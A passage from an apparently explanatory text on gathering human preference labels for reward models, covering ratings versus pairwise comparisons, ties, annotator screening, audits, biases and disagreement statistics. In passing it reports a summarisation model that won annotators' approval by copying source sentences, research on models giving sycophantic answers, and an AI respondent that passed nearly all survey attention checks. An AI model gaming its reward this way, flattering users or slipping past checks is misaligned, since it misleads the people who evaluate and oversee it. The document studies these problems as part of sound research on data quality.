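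| Method | RewardBench score | Score when starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best version of each method scored about the same, since a difference of 0.3 points is roughly nine prompts. Ignoring strength lowered the score by about a point, and adding strength as a margin made up none of that difference when training began from the original model. Only the scaled loss improved on the regression model it started from. This fits the NVIDIA team's view that ratings and preferences contain partly different information, though a gain of 0.7 points on one benchmark is weak evidence.

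The advantage of scaling disappeared when the team trained policies directly on the pairs. On Arena Hard, an automated test of chat responses, DPO scored 52.8 with the ordinary loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with scaling, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points. So strength labels may improve a reward model a little, but nobody has shown that they produce a noticeably better assistant.

### Written reasons

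In the first tests on HelpSteer2-Preference, training on annotators' written reasons lowered performance, even though a reason seems to record more than any other format because it names the feature that decided the choice. The NVIDIA team trained a model to write a justification in the annotators' style and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The reasons were free-form and covered fewer than 7,000 pairs. This training also rewards a model for matching the annotator's phrasing, much of which has nothing to do with quality.

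Work from 2026 uses human reasons differently, to grade the reasons given by generative reward models. These models write a critique of both responses before choosing the better one. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding each choice that matches the human label. A random guess matches the label half the time, and training then reinforces the critique that came before it, even if the critique was poor.

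Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this mismatch occurs. Their test pairs came from HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset with human critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They judged critiques by similarity to the human critique, so some of those counted as flawed may have found a real fault that the annotator missed.

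Their remedy gives a model one point for a correct choice, a bonus if its main arguments match the annotator's, and nothing for a wrong choice. GPT-5 mini judges whether the arguments match. On 49 hand-labelled examples, it identified sound critiques with 86% accuracy when it could compare them with the human critique. Without the human critique, its accuracy was 49%.

The full training set had 164,000 pairs, and only those from HelpSteer3 came with human critiques. A second model learned from those critiques to predict the bonus for the other pairs. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 63.4% with the critique bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper prints 64.8% for the higher figure, but its seven results average 63.4%.) The effect was larger on policies trained with the two reward models. The policy trained with the critique-bonus reward model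 won 52% of head-to-head comparisons against the other and lost 39%, and its responses were shorter. Four AI models judged these comparisons, so the result doesn't show that people would notice the difference.

A single bonus still discards most of what the annotator wrote. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn each human critique into a checklist of points that a good critique should cover. A second model learns to write such checklists for pairs without critiques, and a third marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the three counts, the critique's score is

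$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. When all of the model's attempts at a pair choose the wrong response, the model revises one of those attempts. For the revision, it is given the marked checklist but not the correct answer.

Li and colleagues used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. With two base models, their method beat training on labels alone, imitation of the human critiques, the single-bonus method and the other alternatives on all seven benchmarks. Reasons for a fifth of the pairs were therefore enough to help. Neither project measured how long annotators took to write the reasons, so it is unclear whether using that time to collect more comparisons would have been better.

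### Comparisons against ratings

The NVIDIA experiment compared ratings and preferences as training data. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, studied which format people use more consistently. They asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. Each expert judged the brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality of the 50 paintings in one category. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared 612 pairs, with ties allowed.

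The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and correlated it with the group's ranking. Correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of 1s and 5s from 10% to 81%. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same pairs, all five experts agreed on 29% of the pairs, compared with 42% when they compared the pairs directly.

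However, comparing pairs took far longer, about 108 expert-hours in total, while rating took 7. One expert's comparisons, from roughly 7 hours of work, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings, from about an hour and a half of work in total, correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. These correlations use different reference rankings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but pairs may lose their advantage when experts spend the same amount of time on each method. The experts also always rated the paintings before comparing them, so they already knew the paintings when they made the comparisons.

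Only part of this applies to text. Each expert compared each painting with about 24 others, so a careless judgement had little effect on the ranking. In a typical preference dataset for language models, a response appears in only one pair, so a careless judgement is not averaged out. The unanimity figures, which concern single judgements, are therefore a better guide than the correlations. A person can also see two paintings side by side, but must read two long answers in turn and remember the first. And a response can be factually wrong, which an annotator can check without looking at the other response.

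The evidence from text supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of machine translation by Song and colleagues, in which annotators agreed more when they compared translations side by side than when they marked errors in each one. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score, because a five-step scale is too coarse to separate two good answers.

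Ratings, by contrast, measure how good a response is in absolute terms. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, would have shown that neither the false explanation of sunsets nor the soup recipe was worth imitating.

Comparisons record which response is better but not whether either is acceptable, and this loss matters in practice. In the safety data for Llama 2, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe, and in 35% of pairs both were unsafe. When Meta added this label to the reward model's training, the share of unsafe responses that the model caught rose from 73% to 90%, while its accuracy at picking the preferred response rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

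Models trained on ratings also produce scores with a fixed meaning. The regression model in HelpSteer2-Preference gives scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response below 3. Scores from the best Bradley–Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no fixed meaning. Zhao and colleagues combined the two formats. They used comparisons to order the paintings and set the scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

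### The case for ties

When two responses are equally good, a forced choice makes the annotator report a preference she doesn't have. If she chooses at random, this adds random error, which a large dataset averages out. Suppose the reward model has a score gap of 1 between two responses that she finds equal. Training on her choice either widens the gap with a weight of 0.27 or narrows it with a weight of 0.73, so on average it narrows the gap with a weight of 0.23. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a common treatment of ties in chatbot rankings, which counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. Here, that rule would narrow the gap with the same weight of 0.23 every time.

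Annotators rarely choose at random between equal responses, though. If they pick the longer one 70% of the time, the reward model learns to score it 0.85 points higher for length alone. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses, which also builds a systematic length preference into the labels, but in the opposite direction. The problem grows as models improve. Over Meta's 14 weekly batches of Llama 2 data, the share of pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply.

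A tie option keeps annotators from inventing differences, but they disagree about when to use it. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had people compare 120 pairs of model responses with ties allowed. The five annotators they kept chose a tie 23% of the time. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator marked a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well (an average kappa of 0.68). The annotators mostly agreed on which response was better but differed on how large a difference had to be to justify picking a side.

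Annotators who mark a tie whenever the choice is hard leave out preferences they may well have. Among the painting experts, tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who marked more ties agreed less with the group. Zhao and colleagues conclude that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. Another possible explanation is that the experts who found the task hardest both marked more ties and judged less well.

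How a developer handles ties also affects the scores, and deleting them makes the preferred response look more popular than it was. If 60 annotators choose A, 20 choose B and 20 mark a tie, deleting the ties leaves A with 75% of the votes and a score gap of 1.1. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives A 70% and a gap of 0.85.

Statisticians have long had models with a separate probability for ties. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) sets it out, a response has to overcome a threshold to win:

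$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j - t)$$

The chance of a tie is 1 minus the two sides' chances of winning. With $t$ at 0.5, it is 24% when the scores are equal, 20% when they differ by 1 and 5% when they differ by 3. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds this model and a similar one into DPO. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports gains from a reward model that allows for ties, but its experiments had no ties marked by human annotators, so they don't show how well the method works when annotators mark ties too often.

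An even-numbered scale with an option for a very weak preference on each side avoids much of this difficulty. The annotator still has to lean one way, and the developer can later delete the weakest choices, count them as ties or train on them as they are. A pair of excellent responses and a pair of useless ones would still get the same rating, so the scale also needs a separate option for pairs where both responses are bad.

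## Choosing, instructing and checking annotators

Most prompts have no answer key to grade annotators against. Instead, researchers usually judge some of the comparisons themselves and measure how often annotators choose the same response. Much of what developers do beyond collecting comparisons, from hiring annotators to discarding bad batches, is meant to raise this agreement rate or help them notice when it falls.

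### Recruitment and screening

Before hiring a large group of annotators, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators, talked through disagreements with them, and wrote instructions for the larger group. They recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They paid by the hour, so annotators had no financial reason to rush.

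InstructGPT had to respond to a much wider range of requests, some of them violent, sexual or political. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tested candidates mainly on sensitive material and hired about 40 people.

| Criterion | Test | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising sensitive text | Flag prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings | 75% agreement with researchers |
| Judging quality | Rank several responses to the same prompt | 75% agreement with researchers |
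| Writing with tact | Answer sensitive prompts, which researchers then grade from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of different groups | Name the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | None |

OpenAI used the last criterion because it wanted a team that could recognise offence against many kinds of people, but it could not legally hire by demographic group.

A cutoff is more reliable on a longer test. On a test of 20 comparisons, a candidate whose true agreement rate is 65% has about a 25% chance of reaching a 75% cutoff, and a candidate whose true rate is 80% has about a 20% chance of missing it. With 100 comparisons, those chances fall to about 2% and 9%.

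Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without any screening, to see whether other people would like the trained models. This group liked them at about the same rate as the screened annotators. The unscreened annotators also agreed with each other more often (77.3% of the time) than the screened ones did (72.6%). The screening criteria partly explain this, because three of the four concerned sensitive text and only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts contained any. Still, there is no evidence that the best-known screening procedure in the field made ordinary comparisons more consistent.

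For technical subjects, developers also screen for expertise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages. Requirements were lower for the general subset, which makes up a little under half of the data. The team did not have generalists judge the same pairs, so the dataset doesn't show how much specialist qualifications improved the labels.

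The choice of vendor may affect the labels too. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the general, science and code subsets, and their combined judgements clustered around "better". A company called Translated supplied the multilingual annotators, whose judgements clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. If Scale's training explains the difference, a developer who weights pairs by strength of preference would be giving Scale's pairs extra weight because of how it trained its annotators.

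### Written instructions

Annotators need to know whether truth matters more than giving users what they asked for. For example, a user might ask why a certain politician went to prison when the politician never did. One response invents a fluent account of the trial, and the other corrects the mistake in one dry sentence.

OpenAI gave annotators different priorities when training and evaluating InstructGPT. When Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons to train the reward model, they told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Prioritizing those two in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

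The evaluation instructions tell annotators that they should normally prefer the more truthful and harmless response to the more helpful one. They should choose the more helpful response only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medicine, law or loans. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. All 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's survey said that the instructions were clear, but the instructions still appear to leave a lot of room for disagreement.

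HelpSteer3's guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, clarity, length and complexity of language. Annotators should weigh the effect of mistakes rather than count them. For example, if the question is who won the 2024 European football championship, a response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England but gets both right. (The published text mixes up the two response numbers in this example.) Specialists had further rules. For code, they checked whether the comments made it readable, and for other languages, they penalised responses in the wrong language.

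The guidelines also tell annotators which prompts to skip, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice, prompts containing personal information, and questions about events after July 2024. The resulting data therefore contains no comparisons of medical advice, so a reward model trained on it must score such advice by generalizing from other subjects.

Annotators may also follow every written rule and still reward behaviour the researchers did not want. In the summarisation work of Ziegler and colleagues, the instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They liked the first three sentences of the original text even better. Ziegler and colleagues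 suspect that some annotators used copying as a quick check for accuracy, since a copied sentence is easy to spot and almost certainly accurate.

### Practice items, repeated items and audits

Stiennon and colleagues paid new annotators to practise on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the website immediately showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Annotators who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers moved on to live work.

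During live work, most comparisons went to a single annotator, but each person also received 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool. Answers to the shared questions showed which annotators disagreed unusually often. The researchers sent disagreements back to annotators as feedback, ran office hours and a chat room, and sometimes discussed hard cases by video call.

Standards can also drift as annotators gain experience or new ones join. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a summary from one fixed model and the original poster's own summary in most batches. Because the two sources stayed the same, a shift in how often annotators preferred the model's summary would have meant that the annotators had changed. That rate stayed roughly constant.

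Hidden test questions are another common check. Scale, which collected labels for Ziegler and colleagues, had a few trusted annotators label many items and kept those on which several agreed. It mixed these items into the work of freelancers and removed people who did badly on them. This catches careless annotators, but items on which everyone agrees tend to be easy. The test items also came from the original model, so they became recognisable as the model changed during training.

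To audit annotators, researchers label a sample of each batch themselves and compare their labels with the annotators'. If the true agreement rate is 73%, a sample of 100 comparisons has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so a fall to 65% could go unnoticed. A sample of 400 reduces the margin to about 4 points.

It makes sense to stop buying labels from a weak annotator but still use the ones already paid for, provided the annotator's errors are random. Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their lowest performers, but leaving weaker annotators' labels out of the training data didn't improve the reward model, and removing choices that annotators had marked with low confidence made it worse. This is because weak labels still carry some information. Each choice carries about 0.39 bits if the annotator picks the better response 85% of the time, and about 0.07 bits, a sixth as much,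 at 65%. An annotator who always clicks on the longer response adds a systematic error, so those labels should be removed.

HelpSteer3 filtered its annotations much more strictly. Like HelpSteer2-Preference, it kept only the three closest judgements of each pair and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. It also dropped any pair that an annotator marked as having no valid response. The resulting weighted kappa is 0.89, which Wang and colleagues describe as strong reliability and attribute partly to this filtering.

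The filtering is the main reason to doubt the agreement figure here. In HelpSteer2-Preference, similar filtering raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. If five annotators each chose between two responses by tossing a coin, at least three would choose the same one, so keeping the closest three would show perfect agreement even if nobody had read the responses. Buyers comparing datasets should ask for the agreement figure before filtering.

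### From 2019 to 2020

The two early OpenAI projects differed in how much time they left to catch poor annotators. Ziegler and colleagues left quality control to Scale and asked for labels quickly, because they collected them while the model was training. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. Stiennon and colleagues sent out large batches between training runs, which left time to catch such annotators before the next run used their labels.

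According to the main text of the 2019 paper, its authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time on four-way choices, but with hired annotators only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. The appendix instead gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which annotators agreed with each other, and puts agreement between authors and annotators at 44% for sentiment and 38% for summaries. The table uses the appendix's figures because the appendix is more detailed.

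| | Chance | Researchers with each other | Annotators with researchers | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler, sentiment | 25% | 62% | 44% | 38% |
| Ziegler, Reddit summaries | 25% | 61% | 38% | 46% |
| Stiennon, summaries from one model | 50% | 73% | 77% | – |
| Stiennon, training data | 50% | – | 73% | 72% |

The 77% that people usually quote from Stiennon and colleagues comes from the subset with the most researcher labels. For the whole training set, they estimate 73%.

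The agreement rates of 38% and 77% aren't directly comparable, because two people clicking at random agree 25% of the time on four options and 50% of the time on two. Careful annotators also agree less often when they have more options. For example, the four responses in the discussion of four-way choices had scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. If people choose as the formulas predict, two annotators picking the best of the four would agree 44% of the time. The same annotators would agree 65% of the time on average if they compared those responses two at a time.

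A rough correction is to ask how far agreement $a$ gets from the chance level $c$ towards 100%:

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

By this measure, researchers agreed with each other almost equally in both projects, at 0.47 in 2019 (60% agreement) and 0.46 in 2020 (73%). Annotators' agreement with researchers was between 0.17 and 0.28 in 2019, depending on which version of the figures is right, and rose in 2020 to 0.54 for the subset and 0.46 for the training data. The improvement therefore looks real, and by 2020 annotators agreed with researchers about as well as researchers agreed with each other.

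The correction doesn't remove every difference. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which raises agreement. Their agreement rates also ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best on the easiest. Because they changed the format, the timing and the training of annotators together, the effect of each change is unknown.

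Taking the majority vote of three annotators on each comparison also raised agreement with researchers, from 72% to 77%. But this tripled the cost, and Stiennon and colleagues usually preferred to collect three times as many comparisons instead. Researchers who discussed comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that some disagreement arises because one person notices something another misses.

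### A controlled test of working conditions

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI, a Chinese developer, separated some of these factors in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Annotators then checked new preference pairs under three conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each set of results.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
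|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also guidance for each item | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search and other tools, with a checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Language models wrote the guidance for each item. It covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, which qualities the user would want, and how to judge that pair. In the last condition, annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI assistant run any code.

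The same annotators worked in all three conditions, so differences in their ability can't explain the result. They judged different pairs each time, so they couldn't rely on memory. The team matched the three sets of pairs for task type, objectivity and controversy. They also trained a reward model on each set before the annotators judged it, and the models' scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

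The first gain in the table, 0.4, is smaller than that 0.6, so asking annotators to compare two responses with no help may have achieved nothing. The next gain, from adding item guidance, is 0.7, which is barely larger than 0.6, and only the final gain of 2.1 points is convincing.

That step has several possible explanations. Annotators with tools probably spent longer on each pair, and Liu and colleagues do not compare the conditions at equal cost. If the conditions ran in the order of the table, practice may also have helped. The tools included leading AI models, so some of the gain may come from those models' judgement. Their judgement probably doesn't explain all of it, because in a related test, AI models that filtered pairs without human help or human-labelled examples added only 0.1 points. The benchmarks also contain many questions with a correct answer, where looking things up helps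 most, so the gain might be smaller for poems or wedding toasts.

### Biases that instructions can miss

Annotators can use a search engine to catch false claims, but it won't help them correct for preferences they aren't aware of. Lambert warns that such biases pass easily from the data to the final model, and that the remedies vary widely in how well they work.

Length is the best documented. Annotators judged the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' larger model to be better than the human-written ones about 70% of the time, but its summaries were also longer. After a correction for length, the figure fell to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of this model's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate summaries. Not all of this is error, since a longer summary can cover more. A developer can limit the range of lengths before annotation, as Stiennon and colleagues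 did by keeping only posts whose human summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Another option is to add a term for length when fitting the scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + \gamma(\ell_i - \ell_j)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of a response and $\gamma$ is the pull of length on annotators. Leaving out the last term when scoring new responses removes that pull, along with any real quality that happens to go with length.

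Formatting is harder to deal with because guidelines often tell annotators to reward it. HelpSteer3's annotators could mark a response as "much better" for major differences in readability and formatting, the same label they would use when one response was correct and the other contained a major mistake. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), cited by Lambert, found that both human evaluators and AI judges favour lists, bold text, links and emojis.

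RM-Bench tests reward models by pairing correct with incorrect responses and varying their style. Liu and colleagues report results for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a reward model that NVIDIA trained on human comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference. It picked the correct response 92% of the time when style favoured that response, but only 48% of the time, slightly below chance, when style favoured the incorrect one. The bias may come partly from the underlying language model, so the test doesn't show how much of it came from the annotators. Developers could measure the annotators' share directly by showing them the same content in two formats. They can also strip the formatting from both responses before annotation, unless the prompt asks for a table or a list.

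Annotators can miss mistakes in a response that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied how assertive responses were and found that assertive ones seemed more factually accurate to annotators than they were. In the sunset example, the false claim "The sun cools down in the evening" sounds surer than "This is probably because the light crosses more air." The natural way to counter this is to have annotators check facts before they choose. HelpSteer3's annotators rated each response for correctness separately, could tick a box for incorrect information, and could use a search engine.

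Many annotators write the prompts they judge, so a response that praises the question may flatter the person judging it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that a response was more likely to be preferred in human preference data if it matched the user's views, and that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Lambert mentions an idea, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of having one person write the prompt and another judge the responses. This is awkward for long conversations, because the writer would have to wait for the other person's verdict before every turn.

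The opening words of a response can also sway the choice more than they should. Lambert lists this among the common biases, but the study he cites, by Kumar and colleagues (2025), tested reward models, and there is less evidence that people share the bias. It is plausible that they do, because an annotator comparing two 300-word responses forms an impression early. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators write down what each response meant before comparing them, which offers some protection because annotators can't stop after the first sentence. This would be slow for long responses. A quicker check is to plant an obvious mistake near the end of some responses and see which annotators miss it.

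### Buying comparisons by the week

Most developers buy comparisons from a vendor instead of running all of this themselves. In Lambert's example of a six-week, $500,000 contract, the buyer and vendor spend most of the first weeks on calibration. The buyer inspects a batch, finds that annotators have misread an instruction, and has the vendor correct the mistake before the next batch. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model.

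Lambert doesn't say how many comparisons such a contract buys. If it were 50,000, each would cost $10. Discarding a quarter of them would raise the cost of each remaining one to about $13, and having three people judge each pair would reduce the number of pairs to about 17,000. The published size of a dataset also leaves out some of the work paid for. Ziegler and colleagues note that their counts exclude test questions and the discarded work of poor annotators, and that for a short project these can easily outnumber the labels a model trains on.

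Buyers must book mathematics and coding experts weeks ahead because demand for them is so high, and they can't always postpone if their model isn't ready. In the last weeks, a team new to this may still be paying for comparisons between responses from a model it has lost confidence in. The buyer needs its training software running before the first delivery, or it can't tell the vendor what to fix in time.

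According to Lambert, some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and some advertised companies as clients that had never worked with them. He says vendors discount early batches to win customers and give priority to those with big budgets or famous names. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to release the data, which is partly why so few human preference datasets are public. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of comparisons never contribute to a final model, and regards this as a normal cost of the business.

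### When annotators use AI

Annotators may also submit a language model's judgement instead of their own, by pasting both responses into a chatbot and clicking on whichever it prefers. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarisation task when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Those figures are for a writing task, and a click contains none of the clues to model use that written text does. The rate among today's preference annotators, many of whom are better paid and more closely supervised, could be quite different.

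More recent work suggests that the usual checks would not catch annotators who use a language model to answer. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Such checks catch people who answer without reading the questions, but a language model processes the full text.

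Agreement rates can rise when annotators copy an AI judge. Suppose annotators agree with each other 72% of the time, and half of them start copying the same judge, which agrees with people at that same rate. In a quarter of the pairings, both annotators are copying and always agree, so measured agreement rises to 79%. The developer would see higher agreement while paying human prices for AI labels, including any systematic errors the judge makes.

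HelpSteer3's rules allowed search engines but banned AI tools, and both vendors took measures to enforce the ban. Annotators also had to justify every choice in 10 to 50 words, which leaves some text to inspect. Wang and colleagues wanted human labels because, they argue, labels from an AI judge limit a dataset to that judge's accuracy, and GPT-4, a common choice of judge, favours its own responses.

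Skywork AI took the opposite approach and gave its annotators AI assistants, but did not allow the annotators to rely on them completely. Liu and colleagues still call the result human annotation. A contract that asks only for "human preferences" could therefore allow either arrangement, so a buyer who cares about the difference has to specify which one they want.

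## What disagreement between annotators means

In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, two annotators who judged the same pair chose different summaries 28% of the time. Some of that disagreement was error, which a developer would want to remove, and some may have been a difference in taste, which a developer might want to keep. There are four main causes:

- **A mistake.** An annotator skims the false explanation of sunsets and misses the claim that the sun cools down in the evening.
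- **An unclear prompt or instruction.** A user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response describes such a server, and the other acts like one and waits for a command.
- **Nearly equal quality.** In a case that Gooding and Mansoor (2023) quote in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, two summaries of a post about a road trip got 11 votes each.
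- **Different values or tastes.** A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words and the other 53, and some people like detail more than others do.

The database and necklace examples come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They studied HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four labels on each. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair. They cited length in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in a response in 14% and 24%. Some annotators may have missed these errors or thought them unimportant.

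Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences rather than mistakes. That conclusion depends on the researchers' reading of the pairs, and they agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6). They also left out pairs where every annotator had marked a tie or a slight preference, which removed many pairs whose two responses were nearly equal in quality.

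### What a vote count leaves open

With one label per pair, a developer can't tell whether people disagree. Labels from several people can show a split but not its cause, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* A 50–50 vote could mean that every annotator is unsure and chooses at random, that half always prefer A and half always prefer B, or that they all find the responses equal and pick one only because they have to. Even an unlimited number of anonymous votes would look the same in all three cases.

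Asking the same annotators again separates lasting disagreement from passing disagreement. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the chance that two different annotators disagree about a pair, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one annotator, asked twice, gives two different answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the variance between annotators in their average answer, counting A as +1 and B as −1. Suppose 70% of the votes go to A, so that two annotators disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If annotators contradict themselves 10% of the time, the difference is 32 points, and about three-quarters of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. If they contradict themselves 42% of the time, none of it does.

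The formula assumes that an annotator's second answer doesn't depend on her first. Someone who remembers her earlier choice and repeats it will seem more decided than she is. The data must also record who gave each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) contains a related proof that, without information about the annotators, a broad class of statistical methods can't recover how much people's preferences vary.

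Repeated labels don't distinguish taste from a lasting misunderstanding, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will answer consistently. To find such misunderstandings, a developer can clarify the prompt or instruction and collect new labels. A tie option helps to find pairs of nearly equal quality.

| Cause | Same annotator asked again | Tie option added | Prompt or instruction clarified |
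|---|---|---|---|
| Careless mistake | Often changes her answer | Few ties | Disagreement remains |
| Unclear prompt or instruction | Usually repeats it | Few ties | Disagreement falls |
| Nearly equal quality | Often changes it | Many ties | Disagreement remains |
| Values or taste | Usually repeats it | Few ties | Disagreement remains |

Diagnosing a single pair this way would take many labels. But the formula also holds for averages, so a developer can estimate the lasting disagreement across, say, all creative-writing prompts with only one second opinion and one repeat label per pair.

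### Chance-corrected agreement and shared shortcuts

In the simple correction for chance, $(a-c)/(1-c)$, $c$ was 50% for two options. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, has the same formula, but $c$ is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, and a researcher records whether each chose the longer or the shorter response.

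| | Second annotator: longer | Second annotator: shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: longer | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| First annotator: shorter | 13 | 7 | 20 |

They agree on 74 pairs. Each chose the longer response 80% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated they would still agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19$$

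The researcher could instead record the same clicks as "left" or "right". If the software shuffles the responses, each annotator chooses each side about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48. Only the calculation by length removes the agreement that comes from a shared preference for long answers.

High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Two annotators who always chose the longer response would agree on every pair, with a left–right kappa of 1, even if they didn't read the responses. One way to check for this is to measure agreement on pairs of equal length. If it falls from 74% to around 50%, most of the agreement came from length.

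Weighted kappa, a version for graded scales, counts a small difference between two annotators less than a large one. Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for the unfiltered HelpSteer2 data. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of annotators and allows for missing labels.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for annotators who contradicted themselves. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains their scores for how harmful a prompt is, both on scales of about 100 points. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the similarity of two prompts by the cosine between their lists, which is 1 when the prompts are identical.

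They then compared each annotator's scores for similar items. They counted items as similar if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for PRISM or 0.7 for PluriHarms, and scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by one annotator | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56% | 37% |
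| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

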